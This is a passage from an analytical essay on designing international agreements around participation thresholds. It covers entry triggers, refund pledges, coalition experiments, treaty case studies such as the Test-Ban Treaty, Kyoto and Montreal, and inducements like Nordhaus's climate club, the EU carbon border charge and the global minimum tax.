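An **entry trigger** is a clause that starts the obligations only once enough parties, or parties with enough weight, have joined. An **assurance contract** applies the same idea to pledges, as when crowdfunding sites charge supporters only if a project reaches its target. Schelling included such conditional choices among the ways out of a free-rider problem. Some AI companies have made conditional pledges, and campaigners have proposed a conditional treaty on AI.

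In the threshold example, a trigger of seven removes the risk of moving first. If fewer than six other states sign, the obligations don't start and a signatory loses nothing. If exactly six others sign, signing gives a state 5 instead of 0. States are still tempted to free-ride, because if seven others sign, a state gets 5 by joining them and 10 by staying out.

A trigger of ten removes that temptation too, because no state can benefit without joining. But it also gives every state a veto. If each state independently has a 90 per cent chance of ratifying, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least seven will ratify, but only a 35 per cent chance that all ten will. With a trigger below seven, such as four, the first states to ratify would have to start meeting their obligations before the goal was in reach.

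Why would a state that hopes to free-ride accept a demanding trigger? Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, put this question at the centre of their model, in which countries choose the minimum themselves. Part of the answer is that they choose before they know which of them will end up outside. Suppose the ten states in the steady-benefit example vote on a trigger of s members, and each thinks it has the same chance, s/10, of becoming a member. Its expected gain is

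2s − 5 × s/10 = 1.5s

This is highest when s is ten. The same states that would form a stable club of only three would all vote to require everyone's participation.

They might not keep to that vote, however. If nine states ratify and the tenth refuses, the nine can gain 13 each by starting without it, so they would be tempted to amend the treaty. The tenth would expect this and stay out to get the 18 that an outsider receives. Barrett's theory therefore rules out a trigger of ten in this case. He also notes that most treaties end up with more parties than the trigger requires, and infers that the clause usually helps countries coordinate but does little to deter free-riding.

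A threshold at seven makes the trigger much more credible. Six states that went ahead without a seventh would lose 5 each, so they have no reason to lower the trigger. An entry trigger therefore works best when it matches a threshold that exists independently of the treaty. If the planner sets the trigger above that threshold to prevent free-riding, the members need some way to stop themselves from changing it later.

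### Experiments with minimum numbers

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, let laboratory groups choose how many members a coalition needed in order to form. They put 72 people in groups of six that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, the players first voted on this number, and the most popular choice won. They then had a minute to join or decline, while a screen showed how many others had already done so. Joining cost 10 if the coalition formed and nothing if it didn't.

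In half the groups, each member's contribution was worth about 4.5 to every player, so everyone gained most if all six joined. These groups chose a minimum of six members in 72 per cent of rounds. Coalitions usually formed, and most included all six players.

In the other groups, contributions beyond the third added nothing, so a coalition of three was enough for its members to gain, as in the ten-state example. The best result was for three people to join and the other three to free-ride. With equal payoffs, a coalition of three earned its members 3.5 each and the outsiders 13.5 each, a total of 51, while a coalition of six earned everyone 3.5, a total of 21. Yet the efficient coalition of three formed in only 23 per cent of rounds, hardly more than the 18 per cent for the wasteful coalition of six. Even when a group had voted for a minimum of three, that coalition formed only about half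 the time.

McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality. Some players were apparently willing to give up 3.5 to prevent others from getting 13.5 for nothing. Another possible explanation is that players refused in one round in the hope that someone else would join in the next, since the groups stayed together. But when the same economists later ran the experiment so that no group met twice, participants still frequently blocked coalitions that would have benefited them.

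A trigger that leaves room for free-riders can therefore be harder to meet than expected from the arithmetic alone. A legislature may reject a treaty that would benefit its country because a rival would get the same benefit without contributing. In the threshold example, seven founders might do better to ask the other three for a smaller contribution, even if the goal doesn't require it, so that the founders' own voters see the burden as shared.

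How much the agreement demands also affects who joins. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players joined a coalition whose members had to contribute whatever was best for the group. Asking less of members didn't attract more of them, although theory predicted it would. Results improved substantially when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal was binding on everyone.

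Adopting the lowest proposal is safe for all members because none has to give more than it offered, but it also lets the least willing member set the level for everyone. The published version of *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014) reports a trade-off between participation and commitment, and finds that voluntary coalitions achieved less than ones that everybody had to join. If a goal has a threshold, the lowest offer could easily fall short of it. The founders might use the lowest offer for obligations that are useful at any level, such as funding shared research, and keep a fixed requirement for the restraint itself.

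### Experiments with refunded pledges

A refund protects contributors from losing money if an effort fails. In 1986 the psychologist Robyn Dawes and his colleagues tested how much this protection matters. They gave each member of a seven-person group $5 and promised everyone a further $10 if enough members gave up their $5. Members might refuse because they feared the effort would fail and waste their money, or because they hoped others would pay.

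Some groups had a money-back guarantee, which removes the fear of losing a contribution because too few others contribute. In other groups, if enough people contributed, the experimenters also collected $5 from those who hadn't, which removes the chance to profit from others' contributions without contributing. The second rule raised contributions much more than the first. This suggests that an entry trigger, which works like the guarantee, solves only part of the problem, and possibly the smaller part.

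Refunds appear to help more when the target is demanding. In 1999 the economists Charles Bram Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes ran threshold games in which people could give any share of their money. A high threshold discouraged groups without a refund guarantee. Adding the guarantee made groups more successful, especially when the threshold was high. This makes sense because people have more reason to worry about losing their contribution when the target is hard to reach.

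Pledgers who get a refund when the effort fails still gain nothing, so they may not bother to sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying them a bonus in that case. Suppose an outside sponsor promises 1 to every signatory if fewer than seven of the ten states sign. A state that expects nobody else to sign can now collect the 1 by signing, so the situation in which nobody signs is no longer stable. The sponsor pays at most 6, and nothing if seven or more sign.

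In a crowdfunding experiment published in 2021, Tabarrok and two colleagues found that refund bonuses for early pledges made campaigns more likely to succeed. A small cash bonus is unlikely to persuade governments to ratify a treaty, but a sponsor could offer early signatories something they would value even if the treaty failed, such as training for their inspectors.

### Entry rules in practice

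Most treaties that depend on participation have a trigger for starting their obligations. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* gives examples ranging from the Montreal Protocol, which needed 11 states to take effect, to a convention on the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic, which needed all 13 affected parties. The table compares four well-known rules.

| Treaty | Condition for starting the obligations | Time from adoption or opening for signature to entry into force |
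|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states | 20 months |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 parties with two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | 7 years |
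| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

The Kyoto Protocol's trigger for entry into force had two conditions, one on the number of parties and one on their share of emissions. Iceland became the 55th party in May 2002, which met the first condition, but the second took another two and a half years. Developing countries had no targets under the Protocol, so they could ratify easily, and their ratifications were no evidence that anyone would cut emissions. A trigger gives better assurance of action if it counts only parties that will bear the obligations.

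The emissions condition gave some countries much more power than others. If a treaty needs a share t of the total weight to take effect, any state with a share larger than 1 − t can block it. For Kyoto that meant more than 45 per cent, and the largest share, held by the United States, was 36 per cent. But after the United States rejected the Protocol in 2001, the remaining industrialised countries had about 64 per cent, only nine points more than they needed. Russia had 17 per cent, so it could now block the treaty alone.

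Other governments had to win Russia over. In 2001 negotiators nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that this would help the Protocol's chances in Russia. Russia ratified in November, and Kyoto came into force the following February. Russia had probably always stood to gain from the Protocol, because its emissions had fallen so far since 1990 that it expected to have spare emission rights to sell. A hold-out may delay a treaty it favours to get better terms.

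A state can demand a lot for signing. In the threshold example, if six states have signed, a seventh signature brings each of them 5, or 30 in all, and the seventh state could demand almost all of that.

The seventh state's bargaining power depends on whether another state could take its place. The six need only one of the four states still outside. Each hold-out has less bargaining power if the trigger accepts any sufficiently large state than if it lists the required states by name, because a named state can't be replaced.

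The test-ban treaty has such a list. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the list covers the 44 members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, that had nuclear power or research reactors. The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies. The negotiators chose this rule because several nuclear powers didn't want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. But India objected strongly to a clause that pressured it by name, and refused to sign.

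Even if each of the 44 states on the list had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying and decided independently, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only 41 per cent. In reality the decisions are linked, since Pakistan, for example, watches what India does.

CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) records the treaty's 179th ratification, in July 2026. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time* (2026) reports that nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

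*Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012), a fact sheet from the US government's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, listed 157 ratifications, including 36 from the states that must ratify before the treaty can enter into force. Since then the total has risen by 22, but ratifications from the required states have fallen to 35. A planner who tracked only the total would have thought the treaty was progressing steadily when it had stalled.

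The treaty has probably still had some effect. The Korea Times reports more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, with fewer than 12 in the past three decades. Other causes contributed to the decline, including the end of the Cold War and the ability to study weapons by computer. The treaty organisation already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, but it can't carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force.

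A planner can avoid some of these problems by writing a fallback into the treaty. If the trigger hasn't been met after, say, three years, the states that have ratified could vote to start among themselves. The test-ban treaty lets its ratifiers meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, but not waive the list of states that must ratify. A treaty could also have two triggers, with reporting and inspections starting at a low number and restraint starting at the threshold.

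The treaty also needs a rule for departures. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally stays in force even if its membership falls below the number that started it. In the threshold example, one departure from a club of seven would leave six states paying 5 each for nothing. The test-ban treaty would let a party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had "jeopardized its supreme interests" (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026). A simpler protection is a clause that suspends the costly obligations whenever membership drops below the threshold.

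### Few founders or many

Naím, who made the case for minilateral clubs in 2009, thought that about 20 countries would be enough to make real progress on trade or climate change, and that other problems needed different groups. Small groups can agree faster because they have fewer positions to reconcile. Three founders have three pairs of governments that might disagree, while ten have 45 and 190 have almost 18,000. When time is short, that speed may decide whether the goal is reachable. Small groups can also adopt stricter rules, because they don't have to satisfy the least willing state in the world.

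The political theorist Robyn Eckersley objected in 2012 that a club of powerful states lacks legitimacy if it makes decisions for everyone else. Such a climate club would exclude the countries that suffer most from warming and did least to cause it, and they may refuse to accept rules they had no part in writing. Eckersley still saw a use for small groups, and proposed a climate council within the UN process that would represent the most vulnerable countries as well as the most capable and the most responsible. Robert Gampfer argued in 2016 that research on climate clubs had focused on whether they would be effective and attract members, and had neglected whether they were politically feasible.

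Naím expected excluded countries to complain, but argued that deadlock among 190 states did them no good either. His argument is persuasive if the small group would otherwise do nothing, but less so if the group's early rules become hard to change once others want to join.

The Copenhagen conference declined to adopt its leaders' accord, partly because other delegates objected to how a few governments had settled it. Yet more than 100 countries endorsed the accord within months, and the next year's conference, in Cancún, adopted its main elements over Bolivia's objection. Excluding other governments from the talks delayed acceptance without preventing it, although the accord committed each country only to what it had volunteered.

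The Council of Europe drafted the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, a longer-running example, with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, and opened it for signature in 2001. About 80 states have joined, many of which had no part in the drafting. India has stayed out, partly because it wasn't involved in the drafting. Russia also refused to join and campaigned for a UN treaty instead, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024. A group of states can do a great deal to help police forces share evidence without India and Russia, because each new member makes the group more useful, but it would have failed if it had needed both countries to reach a threshold.

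The legitimacy objection is therefore strongest when the founders depend on the states they leave out. In the threshold example, seven founders can reach the goal even if the other three states reject their rules, but three founders need four more states to accept those rules. They therefore have good reason to include those four in the drafting from the start. This slows the negotiation, but it lets the founders discover an unacceptable clause while they can still change it.

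## Bringing in the rest: penalties, benefits and the order of admission

Founders who need other states to join have to give them a reason. They can penalise outsiders, reserve benefits for members or pay part of a newcomer's costs. They can also choose which states to admit first.

A penalty usually gets stronger as the club grows, because more countries apply it. In the example where the goal needs seven of ten states, restraint costs each state 5. Suppose each member restricts trade with outsiders in a way that costs each outsider 1.2. Three founders can impose a loss of only 3.6, which is less than 5, so no other state joins. Five founders can impose a loss of 6, so a sixth state joins. That raises the penalty for the remaining four to 7.2, and they join too. No state leaves afterwards, because it would save 5 but lose 10.8.

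The penalty therefore has its own threshold of five members, after which the remaining states would join without payment. Three founders could reach it with small payments of 1.4 to a fourth state and 0.2 to a fifth, which would cover the difference between the penalty and the cost of joining. Many clubs stop growing before this point because their founders have neither a strong enough penalty nor the money to pay early joiners.

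### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known proposal for a club with penalties comes from the American economist Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*. He starts with what governments would do without an agreement. In his simplest model, a government that considers only its own citizens sets a carbon price of

national price = share of the world economy × worldwide damage per tonne

An efficient price would equal the full worldwide damage. Ten equal countries would each charge a tenth of that price. With countries of their actual sizes, the average would be about 12 per cent of it.

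Members of Nordhaus's club agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Each can reach it with a tax, a market in emission permits or both. Members also put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus prefers this to a duty on the carbon content of each product, because most of a country's emissions don't come from its exports. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a carbon duty would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

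Nordhaus illustrates the choice with the United States, assuming that the other high-income countries have joined at $25. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining, so it stays out. With a 4 per cent tariff on outsiders, staying out would lose it $15.6 billion in trade and leave it $8.6 billion worse off overall, while joining would bring in $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders and leave it $35.5 billion better off.

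Much of that gain comes from taxing outsiders, so it would disappear once everyone had joined. The choice between staying and leaving would then be much closer. If every other region is a member and the tariff is 2 per cent, leaving would cost the United States $10 billion a year in trade and save it about $8.2 billion in climate costs.

Nordhaus ran a model of 15 countries and regions with four carbon prices and eleven tariffs, from zero to 10 per cent.

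| Agreed carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if every region joins | Regions that join with no tariff | Regions that join with a tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | None | All or most at very low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | None | 9 at 1%; all 15 at about 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | None | About 3 at 2%; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | None | About 4 at 9%; fewer than 15 even at 10% |

He also ran the model without a tariff, starting with the industrialised countries that had targets under the Kyoto Protocol. The coalition collapsed in every run.

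The tariff is less effective at high carbon prices because the cost of joining rises much faster than the penalty. In the model, doubling the price roughly doubles the emissions cut and quadruples its cost. The $8.2 billion that the United States saves by staying out would become about $33 billion at a price of $50 and $131 billion at $100, while the loss from a given tariff would stay the same. With few countries joining, the coalition can't impose much of a penalty, so the others have even less reason to join.

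This is a serious limitation for threshold goals. A club that attracts every country at a price of $25 still cuts emissions by only 18 per cent, and it may be unable to raise the price without some members leaving. Nordhaus did not model a catastrophic threshold, but he suggests that several different combinations of countries could keep the world below it. Such an arrangement, he suggests, might survive one country leaving but not several entering and leaving together.

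### Starting from a few willing countries

Nordhaus designs the whole club first and then asks who would join. Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues (2017), in *The Club Approach*, simulated how a club might grow from a few founders. In their model, each member spends 1 per cent of its national income on cutting emissions. If all 141 participants join (counting the European Union as one), they avoid damage worth 3 per cent of world income. A smaller club avoids damage in proportion to the share of emissions it covers.

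The founders are "enthusiastic": they will cut emissions before anyone else does, but they leave if the club ends up making them worse off than they would be with no club. Other countries join only if their own benefits exceed the cost. Members can attract them by offering better access to their markets and by pledging to cut their own emissions further if a particular country joins.

The table gives the share of world emissions that the club eventually covers, first without conditional pledges and then with them. In a club of the United States and the European Union, the small, medium and large trade benefits would be worth about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75 per cent of each member's income. The small benefit is the most realistic, because the estimated gains from a real transatlantic trade deal were 0.2 to 0.5 per cent.

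| Founders | No trade benefit | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 76% | 0% → 100% |
| United States | 0% → 0% | 41% → 47% | 47% → 77% | 100% → 100% |
| European Union | 0% → 0% | 36% → 50% | 61% → 79% | 100% → 100% |
| United States and European Union | 0% → 50% | 50% → 56% | 61% → 79% | 100% → 100% |
| The 30 most vulnerable countries | 0% → 30% | 30% → 44% | 30% → 80% | 30% → 100% |

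Trade benefits and conditional pledges work much better together than separately. Participation also tends to rise sharply, because each new member makes the club's market more attractive to the next.

In these simulations, China is a poor choice to found the coalition but is easy to recruit later. It produces about 27 per cent of world emissions, so its own cuts would save it roughly 0.8 per cent of its income in climate damage, even before allowing for its above-average vulnerability. A small trade benefit would cover the rest of the 1 per cent cost. The United States produces about 14 per cent of emissions and would save only about 0.4 per cent of its income. Enthusiasm is therefore most useful in countries that would otherwise be hard to persuade.

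Hovi and colleagues think their results help explain why existing climate clubs have achieved so little. A 2012 review of 17 such clubs found that they were mostly forums for discussion. They neither gave members exclusive benefits nor promised deeper emissions cuts if new members joined.

The simulations did not include side payments, which Håkon Sælen, one of the team, studied in a separate version of the model. But the published figures suggest that paying India to join would achieve more than paying Japan. India's membership would save the world about 0.19 per cent of its income and cost India the equivalent of 0.025 per cent. If existing members suffer half of all climate damage, they would gain nearly four times India's cost, so they could cover it in full and still benefit. Japan's membership would save the world only about 1.4 times what it costs Japan.

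Nordhaus leaves payments out of his club because arguments about how to divide the money could break it up. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Any new division is open to the same challenge. The founders can reduce this danger by setting a formula for contributions in advance.

The simulations optimistically assume that all members keep their promises, everyone believes the conditional pledges, and no factories move to countries outside the club. When the team halved the assumed climate damage, clubs achieved little unless the trade benefit was large. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, so the most promising pair of founders is currently unavailable.

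### Retaliation and trade law

Nordhaus assumes that governments will amend trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. This assumption matters because if outsiders retaliate with their own tariffs, members lose some or all of the trade gains that persuaded them to join. Amending the law also requires consent from many of the countries the tariff is meant to pressure.

Trade preferences for club members face a similar problem. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s most-favoured-nation rule, a country that offers lower tariffs to one WTO member must normally offer them to all. Hovi and colleagues suggest that the club could rely on an existing exception for conserving natural resources, present its preferences as a regional trade agreement, or ask for a new exception. They doubt that asking for a new exception would succeed, because countries need climate clubs precisely when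 they can't all agree on climate policy.

The burden also falls unevenly. South Africa's economy emits a lot of carbon for its size, so the country must either make expensive cuts or pay the tariff. As a result, it joined in only 45 per cent of the cases in which Nordhaus applied a tariff, compared with 88 per cent for Canada. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until their incomes rise.

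In Nordhaus's defence, all the regions in his model prefer a club with a modest carbon price and a tariff on non-members to a world with neither. Even regions that stay outside do, as long as the tariff isn't too high, because they benefit from the members' emission cuts. But a government may still resent the tariff and retaliate, even if it would be worse off without the club. Nordhaus himself warns that the dangers to the trading system are large enough to weigh against the benefits.

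### Admitting states in sequence

Countries that are willing to join may still disagree about how high a carbon price the club should require. If each tonne emitted does $25 of damage worldwide, Nordhaus estimates that the best carbon price would be $38 for the European Union, $28 for the United States, $14 for China and $9 for South Africa. If they all negotiate together, the less ambitious countries can pull the price down.

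Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that states can cooperate more deeply if the states keenest to cooperate begin and admit the others in sequence. Latecomers then decide whether to accept an existing standard, and have less influence over its content.

Suppose seven states want a common standard whose benefits go only to members. Their preferred levels are 40, 36, 32, 24, 20, 17 and 13, and staying out counts as a level of 0. Members decide by majority vote, and each state prefers whichever level is closer to its own. If all seven start together, they settle on the median, 24.

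If the three keenest states start alone, they choose a standard of 36. The states that prefer 24 and 20 are both closer to 36 than to 0, so they join. Three of the five members now want a lower standard, and they reduce it to 32. That is low enough for the state that prefers 17 to join. Only three of the six members want to lower it further, which isn't a majority, so the standard stays at 32.

If the goal requires a standard of at least 30, this sequence reaches it but the joint negotiation doesn't. If the goal also requires all seven states to join, the sequence fails, because the last state would rather stay out than accept 32. Admitting that state could also create a majority for a lower standard. The founders might wait until that state's costs have fallen, and require five votes out of seven to weaken the rules.

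The European Union grew in roughly this way, from six founders in the 1950s to 28 members in 2013, and it requires new members to adopt its existing laws. Few threshold goals allow that much time. The method also depends on outsiders wanting the benefits of membership, so it doesn't overcome free-riding by itself.

### Growing slowly enough to keep members' trust

Large groups can fail even when nobody gains by free-riding, because each member worries that somebody else will do too little. In 2006 the economist Roberto Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, tested whether a group can avoid this problem by starting small. Each player chose a level of effort from 1 to 7, without talking to the others, and received

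payment = $0.20 + $0.20 × the lowest choice in the group − $0.10 × the player's own choice

If everyone chooses 7, each player gets $0.90. If one player chooses 1, that player gets $0.30, while anyone who chose 7 loses $0.30. In earlier experiments with similar games, 86 per cent of pairs settled on 7, but the lowest choice fell to 1 in every group of 14 to 16 people.

Weber had five groups start with all twelve members, and the lowest choice fell to 1 in each of them. Another nine groups started with two members and grew to twelve, almost always by one person at a time. Newcomers knew the lowest choice in every previous round. When the nine groups reached twelve members, the lowest choice was still 7 in three of them, between 3 and 5 in another three, and 1 in the remaining three. In the fourth round at full size, it was still above 1 in five of the nine.

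Three more groups grew in the same way, but their newcomers did not know what had happened before they joined. In all three, the lowest choice had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members. Slow growth therefore worked only when newcomers knew that the group had succeeded and existing members knew that the newcomers knew this.

People may also misjudge how fast to grow. In a related experiment, Weber let four participants act as managers and set the pace, and all four initially added people too quickly. Two started again, grew their groups more slowly and reached twelve members with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

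Later work suggests that members can manage growth themselves. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players in a similar game leave or merge groups, and made larger groups more profitable. Large groups with high effort formed in most cases, and players who had doubts at first came to follow the others.

These games are a good model for goals that depend on the least careful member, such as keeping a disease out of a region by inspecting livestock at every border. They are little help in explaining how to attract a state that profits by staying out. The founders need a penalty or a benefit to bring it in, and real clubs have tried several kinds.

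### The Montreal Protocol

About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, including the main producers of ozone-destroying chemicals. From 1990, members had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members, and they later restricted exports to non-members too. A country without its own factories therefore had to join if it wanted a reliable supply for its refrigerators and air conditioners. Companies also had little reason to move production to a non-member, because they couldn't sell the output to members.

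China and India could make the chemicals themselves and had large markets at home, so the trade restrictions put less pressure on them. They wanted help with the cost of switching. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund that would pay developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten more years to meet the limits on the chemicals.

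The club became stricter as it grew. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Membership became universal in 2009.

The Protocol has in practice reached its threshold. Its members have eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040. Industrial countries had strong reasons to act anyway, as Barrett argued, and companies found affordable substitutes. The trade limits and the fund gave countries with less reason to act an incentive to join.

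### The G7's Climate Club and the EU's border charge

In 2022 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, founded a Climate Club that Germany had proposed. Its name resembles that of Nordhaus's club, but members don't have to adopt a common carbon price or put tariffs on outsiders. They work on shared definitions of low-emission steel and cement, and a platform helps developing countries find money and technical advice for cleaner industry.

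The club formally opened in December 2023 with 36 members and has since grown to more than 40. China and India, the two largest producers of both steel and cement, were not among the founding members. Like the voluntary schemes that Green studied, the club has grown because it requires little of its members. Its membership and commitments are still far from enough to transform these industries.

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism puts much more pressure on outsiders, even though it is an EU law with no members to recruit. Since 1 January 2026, importers have owed a charge on the emissions from making iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. They pay it by buying certificates, the first of them in 2027. If the producer has already paid a carbon price at home, the importer can deduct it.

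The charge starts low because the EU still gives its own producers many free permits. Suppose a tonne of imported steel causes 2 tonnes of emissions and the EU's benchmark for free permits is 1.5 tonnes. Under the timetable in force when the charge began, EU producers get free permits for 97.5 per cent of the benchmark in 2026 and none from 2034. The importer therefore pays for about 0.54 tonnes of emissions in 2026 and all 2 tonnes in 2034. At €80 per tonne of emissions, the charge would rise from about €43 to €160.

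The charge gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because they can then keep revenue that their exporters would otherwise pay abroad. Turkey passed a law in 2025 that provides for an emissions market, and China extended its national market to steel, cement and aluminium in the same year. Both countries also had domestic reasons, which are hard to separate from the effect of the charge.

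Nordhaus's objection to carbon duties applies to the EU's charge, which affects only goods that a country sells to the EU. A government with a large home market can pay it without cutting most of its emissions. The charge has also caused some of the conflict that Nordhaus hoped to avoid by amending trade law. India has called it unfair to developing countries, and Russia began a dispute at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. The EU replies that it treats imports like its own products. The charge has made carbon pricing more attractive, but it has not brought in enough producers to leave high-emission goods without a market.

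### The carbon-market coalition launched at COP30

Brazil proposed a more cooperative approach at COP30, the UN climate conference it hosted in Belém in November 2025. Its Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets brings together governments that require companies to pay for their emissions. Eleven governments initially supported it, including China, the European Union, Britain, Canada and Mexico (Marques, *Global carbon market coalition proposed by Brazil has gained membership*). A week later there were 18 (Souto and Otero, *Carbon Market Coalition Welcomes 18 Member Countries at COP30*).

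Formal membership has grown more slowly. Brazil, China and the European Union launched the coalition in Florence on 7 May 2026, and only Germany and New Zealand joined them at the meeting (ICAP, *EU, Brazil, and China formally launch Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets*, 2026). Germany was already part of the EU's carbon market, so its membership added little to the coalition's reach. Any country with a nationwide emissions market or carbon tax can join, and regional authorities can take part as observers (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU, Brazil and China launch coalition to boost integrity and effectiveness*).

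The coalition has plenty of room to grow. The Brussels Times' *EU, Brazil, China unite for stricter carbon controls, offsets, and emissions cuts* counts about 80 carbon pricing schemes in 50 countries. But joining offers countries little that they couldn't get outside the coalition. In the declaration published by the Government of Brazil, members promise to exchange experience on carbon pricing, emissions accounting and the use of offsets, and to explore closer coordination. The declaration doesn't commit them to the far more ambitious plan described in Wikipedia's *Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets*, which includes a shared limit on emissions that falls to net zero by 2050 and a border charge that members run together.

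The three founders produce nearly 39 per cent of world emissions by Hovi and colleagues' figures, although their carbon markets cover only part of this. In the simulations, a costly club founded by China and the European Union collapsed when it offered no trade benefit. The real coalition can survive because membership costs little. It is too young to judge as a route to common carbon pricing, and it has set no date or level of participation for measuring its progress.

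### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax on large companies has a cleverer incentive to join than any of the climate clubs. The G20 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, led the negotiations, and more than 130 governments agreed on the plan in 2021. It sets a minimum rate of 15 per cent for multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

Suppose a company earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, and the minimum rate is 15 per cent. The company's home government can collect the missing 10. If it doesn't, other countries where the company operates can collect it under a backstop called the undertaxed profits rule. Once enough large economies apply these rules, the low-tax country can no longer offer the company a lower total bill, so it does better to raise its own tax and keep the 10 rather than leave it to other governments.

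EU countries, Britain, Japan and others began applying the tax in 2024. Several places known for low taxes, including Ireland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, followed with their own top-up taxes.

The United States helped negotiate the plan but never adopted it. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed an extra tax on investors from countries that used the backstop against American companies. They dropped the proposal after the other G7 governments agreed in June to exempt American groups. In January 2026 more than 140 countries accepted a version of the exemption. American groups still pay any top-up taxes charged by the countries where they earn their profits. But other governments no longer apply the home-country rule or the backstop to them, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes.

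For companies based outside the United States, the tax has largely reached the point at which low-tax countries gain by joining. The exemption for American companies weakens that incentive, because if a low-tax country repeals its top-up tax, no other member can collect the missing amount from those companies under the shared rules. An outsider with a large enough economy can threaten the members in return, and it may obtain an exemption instead of joining. Nordhaus removed this problem from his model by assuming that nobody retaliates.

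### Choosing an inducement

The founders should first ask what each important outsider needs from them. If it needs a product that members control, the founders can bar its sale to non-members, as the Montreal Protocol did with refrigerants. Advanced AI chips may offer similar leverage. Such restrictions work best when outsiders can't easily make the product themselves, and founders should expect capable outsiders to start trying.

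A tariff or border charge can work if an outsider mainly needs access to members' markets and the members' combined market is large enough. The founders should compare the penalty with the full cost of joining, and again before making the rules stricter. They also need a plan for handling retaliation, because a penalty that works only if nobody retaliates is likely to fail against a large economy.

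Some outsiders agree with the goal but can't afford to comply, and money or training helps them more than a threat. A fund should cover the extra cost of compliance after the recipient has done the work. A formula should set each member's contribution to the fund so that members don't renegotiate their shares every year. Payments achieve the most when a country's participation costs little compared with how much it benefits everyone else, as with India in the climate example.

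Other outsiders hesitate because they doubt the members will keep their word. The founders can show them inspection records and let them observe before they join, then admit them slowly enough for existing members to see that the rules are still being followed.

A powerful outsider may not need anything the club can withhold. If the goal can't be reached without that outsider, the founders will probably have to include it in the drafting from the start.

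## Checking whether early steps lead to the large one or replace it

A stepwise effort can seem to be working for years after it has stopped moving towards its threshold, because its members still meet and its partial agreements may still be useful. Somebody therefore has to check whether each step is making the next one easier.

Early steps can make the large one easier to achieve because companies that profit from a new policy lobby for more of it, officials learn how to run it, and equipment gets cheaper. But early steps can also replace the large one. Voters may conclude that the government has dealt with the problem. Members of a small club may come to enjoy privileges they would lose if everyone joined, and two such clubs can become rival blocs with incompatible rules.

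### How early climate policies created supporters for later ones

Polluters oppose a carbon tax immediately because they can calculate what they will have to pay, while many of the companies that would gain from it are small or don't exist yet. *Step-by-Step* (2024), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that this makes the first steps of climate policy in some ways the hardest. It recommends starting with steps that create new interest groups or convert existing ones.

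Jonas Meckling and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument in the journal *Science* in 2015. They proposed that governments begin by supporting green industries. A subsidy for wind power, for example, greatly benefits a few well-organised companies, which then have a reason to support stricter rules for their polluting competitors.

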